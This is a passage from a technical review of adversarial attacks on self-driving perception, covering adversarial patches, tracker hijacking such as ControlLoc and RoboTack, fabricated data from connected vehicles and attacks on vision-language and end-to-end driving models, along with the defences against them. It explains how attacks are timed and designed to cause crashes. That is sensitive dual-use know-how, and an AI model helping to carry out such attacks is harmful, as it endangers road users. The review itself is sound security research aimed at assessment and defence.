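The stricter measure has two weaknesses. One missed person anywhere in the image, even on a distant pavement, counts as a successful attack, and even patches of random noise scored 16–23%. The measure would also reject most move-out attacks. A box shifted by 1 metre may put a car in the wrong lane, but the attack counts as a failure if the box still overlaps the real car.

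Cao and colleagues also measured the longest run in a physical test. They filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person with a patch on the chest. Their patch hid the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 5 to 12 frames for three earlier patches. That would exceed even an R of 60. But the run began only about 4 metres from the person. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in about 9 frames, and it would have had to start reacting 19 metres earlier. A run measured at walking pace is therefore not directly comparable with a window calculated for city traffic, and the distance over which the object stays hidden is easier to compare than the number of frames.

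#### Runs of failures in models that use language

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) measured how many times in a row an attack succeeded against three driving models that describe the scene in words and recommend an action. The tests used two scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In the first, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model overlook a pedestrian on a crossing as the vehicle approached at 30 km/h. In the second, a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model steer towards a concrete barrier at 85 km/h.

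The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5–76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8–6.3% without a patch. The longest unbroken run of such frames averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scenario. The sampled frames were half a second apart, so these runs lasted roughly 3 to 4 seconds, whereas the same number of frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera would span about a quarter of a second. Each approach supplied only 8 to 12 frames, so the longer runs covered most of it.

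Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack. That holds for a filter working on their samples, taken half a second apart. A camera at 30 frames per second would capture 14 more frames between samples, and the study doesn't show what the models would have recommended for those frames, which could include six correct recommendations in a row.

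Where the failures occurred is more worrying, because the patches worked best between 10 and 25 metres. At 30 km/h, a car with a half-second reaction time needs 10 metres to stop, so the attack was strongest over the last stretch in which the car could still have avoided the pedestrian. The patch came into view at about 30 metres, though, and a car whose model recognised the pedestrian earlier would have had time to start braking.

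The most direct measure is the number of runs that end in a collision, which *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) uses for pedestrians. The next most useful is braking delay, because multiplying it by the vehicle's speed gives the stopping distance lost. It needs to be reported with the number of failed stops, because the average delay leaves out these worst cases.

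Some ordinary failures show the same pattern as an attack. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash in which nobody interfered with the driving system, Apollo. Apollo perceived the obstacle only 45% of the time in the 4 seconds before impact. Its perception became reliable about half a second before the crash, which is the time the car in the example above needs to begin braking.

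### Trials that varied the length of the attack

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, tested attack duration on the QCar 2, a small research car that drives on an indoor track. The car's task was to stop at a stop sign. Once it had detected the sign reliably, they covered the sign's image with an adversarial patch for a set time. They counted late braking as a failure even if the car eventually stopped.

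| Attack duration | Frames without a detection | Failed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 s | 48–58 | 100% |

The failure rate rises steeply between half a second and one second, as expected if the attack must outlast a fixed window. The exact durations apply only to this car. The recordings cover speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, so a one-second attack hides the object for 1 to 2 metres of the approach. At 50 km/h, it would hide the object for about 14 metres.

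In a second set of trials, the attack lasted for a random time between 0.5 and 3 seconds. The car stopped correctly in all 30 trials without an attack but in only 5 of 30 with one. In those five, it reached the required stopping position an average of 2.65 seconds after the first valid signal to stop, compared with 0.16 seconds normally. That average excludes the 25 failures, so it understates the delay.

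When the patch covered only 30% or 60% of the sign, the attack had gaps in which the detector occasionally recognised the sign. The car still braked every time, because its control software added up detections over time instead of requiring an unbroken run. With 90% or 100% coverage, the car never braked.

Tsai and colleagues also tested a correction method that estimates the true distance when the camera and LiDAR disagree. It raised the number of correct stops under attack from 5 to 24 out of 30. Most of the remaining failures occurred in 3-second attacks, which were too long for the method to compensate for.

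### RoboTack: choosing the moment

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that timing matters. It presented RoboTack, malware that runs inside the vehicle and alters the images from one camera. RoboTack assumes a much more powerful attacker than a roadside patch does, one who knows the driving software and has access to the live camera feed.

RoboTack decides when to attack by estimating a safety margin:

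safety margin = distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything − stopping distance

The stopping distance here assumes the hardest braking that is still comfortable. RoboTack first checks whether the nearest object suits a move-in, a move-out or a removal. A small neural network then predicts how far an attack of a given number of frames would reduce the margin. RoboTack attacks only if the margin would fall far enough, and it chooses the shortest attack that achieves this. In each frame, it shifts the object's box by no more than the detector's normal error, so that the attack resembles noise.

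The researchers tested it on Apollo 5.0 in a driving simulator, with two cameras running at 15 frames per second and a LiDAR. The ego vehicle usually cruised at 45 km/h. For comparison, they ran the same attacks in the same scenarios with a random start and a random length of 15 to 85 frames:

| Target and attack | Median length, timed attack | Crashes, timed | Crashes, random |
|---|---|---|---|
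| Vehicle ahead, removal | 48 frames (3.2 s) | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Vehicle ahead, move-out | 65 frames (4.3 s) | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| Crossing pedestrian, removal | 14 frames (0.9 s) | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian, move-out | 32 frames (2.1 s) | 84.1% | 3.5% |

Overall, the timed attacks caused crashes in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%), compared with 5.1% of runs for the random attacks in the table. Timing and length together therefore made crashes about ten times as likely, but the experiment does not separate their effects because both varied at random in the comparison runs. The paper instead compares the timed attacks with random attacks that caused no crashes in 131 runs. That comparison is less fair because those runs used a different scenario and also randomized the target and the type of attack.

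In these results, a "crash" means a safety margin below 4 metres, because the simulator halted at shorter distances. Apollo attempted emergency braking in all of these runs, and some might have ended in a very hard stop instead of a collision.

An attack needs 14 frames for a pedestrian and 48 for a vehicle because the critical window is shorter for pedestrians. The LiDAR detected vehicles from farther away than pedestrians. When the camera detected a distant pedestrian and the LiDAR did not, the disagreement delayed the pedestrian's entry into Apollo's list of objects, which left the attacker less time to cover.

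Jia and colleagues needed two or three frames to hijack a tracker, but RoboTack's attacks generally lasted 10 to 65 frames. RoboTack typically spent 4 to 20 frames moving the object to its false position, and spent most of the attack keeping it there until the vehicle could no longer stop.

Timing mattered much less for move-in attacks than for move-out or removal attacks. When the target was a parked vehicle, timed move-in attacks forced emergency braking in 94.6% of runs and randomly timed ones in 50%. When the target was a pedestrian standing beside the lane, the figures were 78.5% and 48.1%. A move-in attack can force braking at many moments, but a move-out or removal attack must be active at the last point where the vehicle could brake in time to avoid a collision, and randomly timed attacks rarely were.

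## Do attacks that fool perception also make the vehicle crash?

Researchers usually test an attack by running perception software on recorded images and counting its mistakes. A high count does not mean the vehicle would crash, because the mistakes must also come at the right point in the approach, as RoboTack's results showed.

In a *closed-loop test*, the software drives the vehicle, usually in a simulator, and its decisions change what the sensors record next. In a recording, the next image is the same whatever the software decides. Feedback from the software's decisions can weaken an attack, because if the vehicle slows down after one brief detection, the detector has more time to find the object again. It can also make an attack worse, because if the vehicle steers slightly off course, its sensors record the road from an unfamiliar angle and the software may make further errors.

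Closed-loop tests also include the software that comes after perception, which can cancel out a perception error. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested adversarial patches in the CARLA simulator on three driving programs from a public competition. Two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, use a neural network to predict points for the vehicle to follow. If those points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule makes the program steer towards the target instead. Some patches misled the network without changing where the vehicle went. Attacks meant to stop the vehicle often worked across programs, while attacks on steering had to get past each program's own rules.

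### Replaying real camera errors in a simulator

Driving a real automated car at a patched sign is dangerous and expensive, but a simulated image may not show how a printed patch looks to a real camera. Wang, Luo and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, the first study to measure whether well-known patch attacks on stop signs affect the whole vehicle. Their method had four steps:

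1. They printed full-size stop signs with patches from earlier studies and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. The sign stood at the roadside, as it would on a real road.
2. They ran detectors on the video and calculated how often each one found the sign in each stretch of about 5 metres.
3. A simulated car then approached a simulated sign, and the researchers deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. If a patch hid the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, they deleted each detection there with a probability of 60%.
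4. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard control software. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

This method preserves the effects of real paper, daylight and lenses, while the simulated car still reacts to what it detects. Its main weakness is that random deletion breaks up the long runs of misses that occur in real video, so it may understate a patch's effect on an object the car is already tracking.

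### Five stop-sign attacks, no violations

Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of patch and detector. The patches hid a stop sign from the detector 5% to 71% of the time, averaged over all distances. None of them made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h) in the cases where the car could reliably stop for an unaltered sign.

The 71% average is misleading because it mostly reflects the weakness of YOLOv2, an old detector that could not find even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged in the same way, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points.

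The patches worked best at long range, where hiding the sign made no difference to braking. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found one of the patched signs in 90% of frames. In every case, the tracker was tracking the sign before the car reached the last point where it could stop.

The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. In a separate test at 35 mph, one of the original patches caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of an older version of Autoware. The gentler braking increases the braking distance from about 20 to 36 metres, and at 36 metres the patch hid the sign almost every time.

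### Designing the patch for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches with the whole vehicle in mind. Earlier researchers had trained each patch on signs of many sizes, giving every size equal weight. On a real approach at constant speed, a distant sign grows slowly in the image and a near one grows quickly, so the camera records many more frames in which the sign is small:

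number of frames at a given image size ∝ 1 ÷ size²

A camera therefore records about 11 times as many frames with the sign 30 pixels wide as with the sign 100 pixels wide. For the new patches, the researchers weighted each size by how often it would realistically appear. They also left out distances at which the car could no longer stop or could not yet detect the sign. They call the remaining stretch the system-critical range, which closely matches the critical window described earlier but is measured in metres instead of seconds.

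The table compares the original patches with the redesigned ones. Each violation rate comes from 10 runs. A dash marks a speed that the researchers left out of the comparison because the car did not stop reliably even for an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Sign hidden in the critical range | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
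| YOLOv3 | 34% → 66% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 27% → 57% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Neither change was enough alone. Realistic weights raised the rate to about 20%, and the narrower range raised it to about 28%.

In the YOLOv5 results, whether a patch caused a violation depended on the distances at which it hid the sign. The redesigned patch hid the sign in 93–100% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, so a car at 35 mph had no track of the sign when it reached the last point where it could brake in time. Between 10 and 15 metres, the patch hid the sign in only 4% of frames. A car at 25 mph can still stop from about 10 metres, so it detected the sign in time. The patch caused no violations at that speed until the researchers adjusted it again, and the adjusted patch caused a violation in only one of 10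 runs.

### Pedestrians were easier to hide

The study's most quoted finding, that earlier attacks had no effect on the vehicle, applies only to stop signs. Wang and colleagues also replayed detection rates for a person wearing a patterned T-shirt from an earlier study. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of 90 runs, and a redesigned pattern in about 82%.

Here too, collisions were much more common at higher speeds. Averaged over the three detectors, the original T-shirt caused collisions in 7% of runs at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. With the redesigned T-shirt, the rates were 57%, 93% and 97%.

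The original T-shirt worked at shorter range than the original sign patches, which helps to explain the difference. Against YOLOv5, the shirt hid the person in about 37% of frames between 15 and 25 metres, while the sign patch hid the sign in less than 12%. But the detectors themselves may account for part of the collision rate. The results do not include runs with an ordinary T-shirt, and YOLOv2, which had trouble detecting distant signs, had the highest collision rate under the original attack.

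### ControlLoc, from recorded images to simulated crashes

Wang and colleagues studied attacks that make objects disappear from a vehicle's perception. ControlLoc, an attack developed by Ma and colleagues, shifts an object's perceived position. They tested it on recorded images, on a real car outdoors and with Apollo driving in a simulator. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

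Tracker hijacking requires the bounding box to shift and then disappear, and a fixed print cannot cause both in turn. Ma and colleagues therefore put a monitor on the back of a car and hid four altered frames in an ordinary advertisement, one to shift the box and three to suppress it.

ControlLoc designs these frames in two stages. The first finds where on the car's rear a patch most influences the detector. Placing the patch there raised the success rate to 85%, compared with 20% for a random location. The second stage chooses a false box as far from the true one as the tracker allows, then alters the image until the detector reports only that box. ControlLoc first makes the false box the only one near the car, then corrects its position and shape, to avoid the conflict between goals that made the 2019 method fail.

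| Stage | What counted as success | Move-in | Move-out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | the car's true box matches no track | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Video of a real car outdoors | the car's true box matches no track | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79% |
| Apollo in a simulator (results section) | unneeded emergency stop or collision | 82.9% | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Apollo in a simulator (abstract) | unneeded emergency stop or collision | 96.3% | 72.5% | 84.4% |

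The first stage covered every combination of four detectors and four trackers on clips from two public datasets. Successful attacks needed an average of 2.8 frames, close to the two or three that Jia and colleagues found. Apollo's tracker was the hardest to hijack, but the attack still succeeded 96.9% of the time.

Outdoors, the researchers filmed the car and its monitor from a moving vehicle, then ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the video. They made 360 recordings, covering four sideways positions, six backgrounds and three kinds of light. The attack succeeded in 87% of recordings under cloud, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. The monitor looked dim in bright sun and caused glare at night. The drop from 98.1% to 79% is a useful estimate of how much real light and viewing angles reduce this attack's success rate. The estimate is inexact because the outdoor test used only one detector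 and one tracker.

For the last stage, the researchers measured how the hijacked tracks had moved outdoors and gave Apollo the same false movements in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo's planner and controls then drove the vehicle among other traffic, sometimes in rain or fog. In runs without an attack, Apollo never crashed or stopped unnecessarily. These runs test how Apollo reacts to a hijacked track, but the simulated camera did not process the altered frames.

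#### Two sets of results for the same test

The paper gives different simulator results in its abstract and its results section, with no explanation. Neither set looks like a typing error, because the two rates in each place match the average stated there. A June 2024 preprint by Ma and colleagues gave a third average, 81.3%, so the researchers may have repeated or extended the experiment without updating every part of the text.

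The discrepancy matters little for move-out attacks, where the collision rate is either 72.5% or 72.1%, but the gap of 13 percentage points for move-in attacks is too large to ignore. The lower figure is probably safer to use, because the results section discusses how success varied with speed and position.

The simulator runs appear to begin with a track the attacker has already hijacked. If so, the chance that an attack works from start to finish is the outdoor rate multiplied by the simulator rate. With the figures from the results section, a move-out attempt would cause a collision about 51% of the time (0.705 × 0.721), and a move-in attempt would cause an emergency stop about 72% of the time (0.870 × 0.829).

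#### Why speed affects the two attacks differently

ControlLoc's move-out attacks generally worked better at higher speeds, and its move-in attacks worked less well. Both patterns arise because a faster vehicle travels farther while the false track lasts.

A slow car usually still has room to stop when a brief attack wears off. Suppose a move-out attack makes the lane look empty for one second, although a stationary car is blocking it. At 10 km/h, the driverless car covers 2.8 metres in that second and then needs less than a metre to brake at 6 m/s², so it will hit the stationary car only if it was within about 3.5 metres when the attack began. At 50 km/h, it covers 14 metres and needs another 16 to brake, so an attack that begins up to 30 metres away can cause a crash.

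In a move-in attack, the false track takes time to reach the lane. Suppose it takes one second, and the driverless car is 15 metres from the parked car when the attack begins. At 20 km/h, the driverless car is still 9 metres away when the track enters its path, so it brakes. At 70 km/h, it has already passed the parked car by then, so it does not brake.

This is harder when the target is farther to the side, because its track has to move farther. At 70 km/h, the average displacement that Ma and colleagues achieved outdoors was too small for the target farthest to the side. At 10 km/h, however, success was also relatively low for the nearer of the two move-in positions, which the explanation above does not predict.

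### False data from another vehicle

An attacker may not need to disturb a vehicle's own sensors if the vehicle accepts data from other vehicles. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* studies connected vehicles that combine their own sensor data with their neighbours'. The attacker is a neighbour with a valid identity in the network, and it alters the data it shares so that a third vehicle appears up to half a metre from its true position.

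A shift of half a metre is usually too small to trigger a consistency check, but the error grows as it passes through the software. Three shifted frames typically produced a tracking error of 1.4 metres, which the prediction software turned into an average error of 3 to 5 metres in the vehicle's predicted path.

On recorded data, an attack counted as dangerous if the predicted path came within 3 metres of the targeted vehicle. When the attacker knew the prediction model, this happened in 25–46% of scenes from a simulated dataset. In a smaller set recorded with real vehicles, it happened in only five of 45 scenes (11%). The study's headline figure of up to 50% comes from the simulated data.

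The researchers then ran the attack live in CARLA, where the targeted vehicle could react. As mentioned in the previous section, move-in attacks caused braking in 9 of 12 runs, and move-out attacks delayed braking in 4 of 10. In the worst move-in run, the vehicle slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on a clear road. The paper illustrates one collision from the move-out runs but does not give the total number of collisions.

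The closed-loop runs are good evidence that small position errors can change what a vehicle does. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in traffic, because the attack needs a suitable vehicle close to the target, and every run included one by design.

### Errors written directly into the object list

Ganiuly and colleagues wrote errors directly into the object list, so they did not test whether an attacker could cause those errors. Hidden vehicles and phantom obstacles caused the collisions and false emergency stops already reported from their simulations. They report no collisions in the main scenarios across 720 runs without inserted errors.

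Errors in distance also affected braking, even when no objects were missing. When perception overstated distances by 20%, braking on the highway began half a second late on average, and the time to collision fell below 1 second in 18.7% of runs. When perception understated distances, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent in the tests with biased distances.

When an object repeatedly disappeared and returned, the vehicle alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% when another vehicle had just cut in. An attack with a modest success rate could therefore disrupt its driving without hiding anything for long.

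These percentages describe how the controllers react once an error exists, not how often an attacker could produce one. They also depend on the error sizes and durations that the researchers chose, and the controllers followed simple fixed rules. The braking figures for runs without errors are also inconsistent. The paper reports that braking never exceeded 6.0 m/s² in these runs, but elsewhere compares attacked runs with a baseline in which 4.8% exceeded 6.5 m/s².

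### What happens to end-to-end driving models?

An end-to-end model may have no object list to corrupt, so closed-loop driving is the most direct way to test it. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1-kilometre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. Both models combine cameras with LiDAR, but the attacks changed only the camera images. The first blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added faint patterns that make detectors report ghost objects. The third added coloured stripes to imitate electromagnetic interference.

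The researchers used CARLA's driving score:

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty for infractions

The penalty starts at 1. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, each collision with a pedestrian by 0.5 and each red light the vehicle runs by 0.7. The table gives the scores under the strongest setting of each attack, with Transfuser first and Interfuser second. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.

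| Frames attacked | Blur | Ghost objects | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.1 / 1.5 | 5.4 / 50 | 0.3 / 60 |
| Every 4th frame | 18 / 26 | 22 / 35 | 100 / 13 |
| Every 11th frame | 36 / 70 | 60 / 42 | 22 / 100 |

When the blur was continuous, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Blurring every fourth frame still led to three collisions. Judging by the penalty, two were with vehicles and one was with a pedestrian.

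Inserting ghost objects does not always make the vehicle stop cautiously. At the strongest setting, with every frame attacked, Transfuser completed the route but had five collisions and ran a red light. This may be because the patterns disturbed its whole view of the scene instead of adding one clear obstacle in the lane.

Interfuser generally performed better under attack, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that limits its actions. The same caution lowered its score in normal driving, where it stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

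The results for interference are too irregular to support a ranking. Attacking every 4th frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, but attacking only every 11th frame reduced it to 22. Interfuser scored 100 under some of these attacks, better than with no attack. The researchers suggest that the position of the stripes mattered. Chance is another likely reason, since the scores look like the results of single runs, and one collision with a vehicle can reduce a perfect score to 60. The collapse under continuous blur is much too large to be due to chance, but a difference of 30 or 40 points may be.

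#### When the scoring hides the effect

A closed-loop score based only on infractions, such as collisions and running red lights, can also be misleading. Under continuous strong interference, Transfuser committed no infractions because it covered only about 3 metres of the route.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) finds a similar problem in Bench2Drive, the leading closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models. Across eight models, the benchmark's comfort score had a 0.97 correlation with the time a vehicle spent standing still. With a corrected measure, the correlation fell to 0.06. An attack that made a vehicle stop for a phantom obstacle could therefore improve the vehicle's comfort score.

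The same paper found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering angle with one that aims the vehicle at the next point on the route. The paper did not test attacks, but in an attack test this could make a model look more resistant than it is, because the test software would be doing some of the steering.

### How well do these results apply to real vehicles?

Most of these studies used few runs. If an attack succeeds in 4 of 10 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. For 9 of 12 runs, the range is 43% to 95%. The stop-sign result is firmer than 10 runs per setting would make it alone, because the original patches caused no violations in any of the six settings in the table above. If the true rate was the same in all six, those 60 runs put it below about 6%. Repeated runs on the same simulated road do not show what would happen on a different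 road.

The software is also older and simpler than what commercial fleets use. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 date from 2017 and 2018. The driving programs that Wong and colleagues studied entered the competition between 2019 and 2023, and the researchers know of no deployed vehicle that uses them. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both used the LGSVL simulator, which LG stopped developing in 2022. The simulator can still calculate braking correctly, but other researchers will find it harder to repeat the tests with current software.

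Newer software could change the results in either direction. A better detector may detect a patched sign from farther away, giving the vehicle more time to brake. But Wang and colleagues obtained their 100% violation rate at 35 mph with YOLOv5, the newest of the three detectors they compared. YOLOv5 detected unaltered signs from far enough away for the car to stop at that speed, so the patch could affect the outcome over a longer part of the approach.

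Physical tests have not shown whether these attacks cause crashes at normal driving speeds. Sato and colleagues' Autoware vehicle hit a mock car at only about 5 km/h, and the cars in ControlLoc's outdoor tests supplied video but did not respond to it. Testing a collision at 50 km/h would require a full-size vehicle, a soft target and a closed track. Researchers would also need access to the driving software to find out why it failed.

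Few researchers have that access to commercial vehicles. Ma and colleagues did not test any, and they cite earlier research in which attacks generally had little effect on commercial systems. They still consider Tesla's software a possible target because a patent describes a short-term memory for hidden objects that resembles the reserved age of a tracker. A patent does not show how the software in the cars handles a false position or whether another part of the system would correct it before the car braked.

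## Which safeguards limit the hazard?

A safeguard against a hidden obstacle has to work before the last braking point, which leaves at most 2.7 seconds in the earlier 50 km/h example. A late safeguard can still help against a false obstacle by cutting the braking short. In the earlier rear-end example, the cars did not collide if the braking lasted only half a second.

Checks on camera data also have to run fast enough to keep up with the camera. *TrackShield* (2026) puts the usual time for camera-based perception at 33 to 100 milliseconds per frame. The check on data from other vehicles in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* fits easily within that time, adding less than 5 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues say that *certified* defences, which mathematically guarantee a model's output against certain attacks, are generally too slow. They also tried five simple image filters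 against ControlLoc. One of these, median blur, weakened the attack somewhat but also made the detector less accurate on ordinary images.

### Choosing H and R

A larger hit count (H) filters out longer-lasting false objects, but real objects must pass the same test. The delay grows quickly if the detector sometimes misses the object, because each miss restarts the count. If the detector finds a real object in a share p of frames, independently, then:

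average number of frames before a track exists = (1 ÷ p^H − 1) ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 90%, a camera at 30 frames per second and a car at 50 km/h, the results are:

| H | False objects filtered out | Average delay for a real object | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | shorter than 0.07 s | 0.08 s | 1 m |
| 6 | shorter than 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 4 m |
| 15 | shorter than 0.5 s | 1.3 s | 18 m |
| 30 | shorter than 1 s | 7.5 s | 105 m |

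Requiring an object to appear in six consecutive frames (H = 6) is already enough to protect against random errors. If a false box has an independent 20% chance of appearing in the same place in each frame, the chance that it appears in any given six consecutive frames is less than 0.01%. Raising H to 15 would force an attacker to sustain a false object for half a second, but it would also add an average of 14 metres to the stopping distance for real objects. An attacker who can sustain the object for a second with a projector or laser would still succeed.

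A larger reserved age (R) keeps a real object on the list when the detector briefly misses it, but it also prolongs a hijacked track. The last column below assumes that the detector misses a real object in half of the frames in the 80-frame critical window, again independently.

| R | Time a track survives without a match | Distance travelled | Chance that random misses delete a real track |
|---|---|---|---|
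| 5 | 0.17 s | 2 m | 73% |
| 15 | 0.5 s | 7 m | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1 s | 14 m | almost zero |
| 60 | 2 s | 28 m | almost zero |

An R of 15 therefore handles random misses almost as well as an R of 60 and limits hijacking much better. In the earlier example of a parked car whose box shifts by 0.5 metres, the hijacked track blocks the driverless car's path for more than a second with R at 60, but for only a quarter of a second with R at 15. However, real misses often come in long runs, for example when a passing van hides a pedestrian for a second. No value of R protects well against both hijacking and removal, because a shorter R also makes objects easier to remove. With R at 15, an attacker can delete an object's track by suppressing it for 15 frames.

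Ma and colleagues suggest managing unmatched tracks more strictly, for example by using the tracker's confidence in each one. A planner could then brake gently for a track that has gone several frames without a match, and reserve hard braking for objects the detector still finds. Ma and colleagues did not test this approach, and they note that it must not create new errors in normal driving. *TrackShield* limits the number of new tracks and removes young or weakly matched ones, but it is meant to stop attacks that overload the tracker. A hijacked track usually belongs to an object the tracker has followed for some time, so removing young tracks would not help.

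### Does the object look and move as it should?

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes another safeguard, PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's reported motion fits its type. A small neural network predicts the object's type from the size and movement of its bounding box over several frames. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, a "pedestrian" who stays directly ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h is probably a misidentified vehicle.

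PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks in which a monitor or projector on a real vehicle made the detector mislabel an object. It missed the other two because both vehicles were moving at about 3 km/h, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It cannot detect object removal, because a missing object has no track to examine.

Man and colleagues state that PercepGuard needs only five frames. They tested it on driving videos that ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of motion. They say five frames would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but objects move much less in that time, and the test does not show that so little motion would be enough. PercepGuard also raised false alarms for 5% of objects. If errors are independent, a car with ten objects around it would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

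Tracker hijacking is the main weakness of this approach. Ma and colleagues found that ControlLoc evaded PercepGuard in 98.8% of cases, because a hijacked car still appears to move like a car. PercepGuard is designed to detect wrong labels, and hijacking leaves the label correct. Man and colleagues had thought it might also detect hijacking, because a fixed patch could hardly keep a false movement consistent. Muller, Man and colleagues tested this in *VOGUES* (2024), and PercepGuard detected none of their hijacks, which imitated lane changes.

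PhySense, a defence that Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested on recorded data and in real driving, uses more evidence: an object's fixed features, its behaviour and its interactions with other objects. The ControlLoc attack still evaded PhySense in 89.16% of cases. The patch barely changed the car's appearance, and moving sideways into or out of a lane is ordinary behaviour for a car.

VOGUES looks for the parts of an object, such as a car's wheels and roof or a person's head and limbs, and checks that they lie inside the tracked box. After a hijack, the shifted box contains no parts, and the real car's parts have no box around them. In its developers' tests, VOGUES detected 30 of 33 real-world vehicle hijacks. It ran at 23 frames per second on a laptop, so it would process about three of every four frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera. It cannot detect inserted objects, because a convincing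 image of a person also has a head and limbs.

The two sets of results for VOGUES differ most on false alarms. Its developers reported them in 1.78% of normal driving samples, while Ma and colleagues measured an average of 95% in normal scenes with several tracked objects. The developers had used a tracker that follows one object at a time. With many objects, the software must match parts to boxes, and it often does this incorrectly. *FlyTrap* (2025) similarly found that PercepGuard raised fewer false alarms in videos with a single tracked object than in its original, more complex driving tests.

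The 95% figure shows that VOGUES in its current form is unusable in traffic, because an alarm that sounds almost all the time gives the planner no information. It does not show that ControlLoc can evade VOGUES. Better matching of parts to boxes might make it usable, and Ma and colleagues still consider consistency checks promising. They are more doubtful about VisionGuard and PhyScout, which look for inconsistencies over time. They argue that a hijacked track moves too smoothly to trigger either defence, but they did not report a test.

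*AD²* describes a detector for end-to-end driving models that compares the overlapping views of three cameras with each other and with the views from the previous moment. The detector could reveal an attack that disturbs one camera's images, but it might miss a printed pattern on a real car, which would appear consistently in every camera that can see it.

### Do the sensors agree?

A second sensor can reveal a false position that seems plausible from camera data alone. How much it helps depends on which sensor the software gives more weight. When Ma and colleagues gave Apollo both camera and LiDAR data but made the camera the main sensor, ControlLoc still caused a collision or emergency stop in 76.8% of runs, almost the same as the 77.5% in their main simulator test. With LiDAR as the main sensor, Apollo could often correct the error.

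Giving LiDAR priority when sensors disagree only moves the vulnerability to the LiDAR, which an attacker who knows the rule can target. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise argues that adding sensors helps against random attacks but not against one aimed at a particular sensor that the attacker already knows. An assessment should therefore count combining sensors as protection against camera attacks only after testing the rule the vehicle actually uses when they disagree.

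A filter can remove suspicious points from LiDAR data before the detector processes them, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*. Filtering works better against false points than missing ones, because a removal attack may leave nothing in the data to restore.

### A monitor outside the main software

A simple, separate program can check the main perception software without repeating all its work. Buerkle and colleagues combined two checks. The first divides the area around the vehicle into square cells and uses LiDAR points to mark which cells contain something solid. It raises an alarm if the main software reports an object where no cell is occupied, or fails to report one where a cell is occupied. The second checks whether an object's reported motion is physically possible.

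The checks took about 17 and 12 milliseconds on a processor simple enough for safety certification. This is fast enough to leave nearly all of the critical window for braking. The two checks detect different errors:

| Error | LiDAR check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift in position | reliable from 0.7 m with 0.5 m cells, or 0.4 m with 0.2 m cells | misses it |
| Brief shift in position | similar to a constant shift | reliable from about 0.4 m |
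| Brief error in speed | misses it | reliable from 2 m/s |
| Constant error in speed | misses it | reliable from 6 m/s |

The motion check might detect the start of a hijack. With the settings that Buerkle and colleagues used in their analysis, it flags a sudden change in speed larger than:

7 m/s² × time between frames + 1.4 m/s

At 30 frames per second, the limit is about 1.6 m/s. In the hijacking example, the parked car's estimated sideways speed jumps from zero to 3 m/s in one frame, which would trigger an alarm. With a velocity gain of 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would jump to only 1.5 m/s, which would not trigger the alarm. These results are predictions, because Buerkle and colleagues tested artificial faults instead of attacks.

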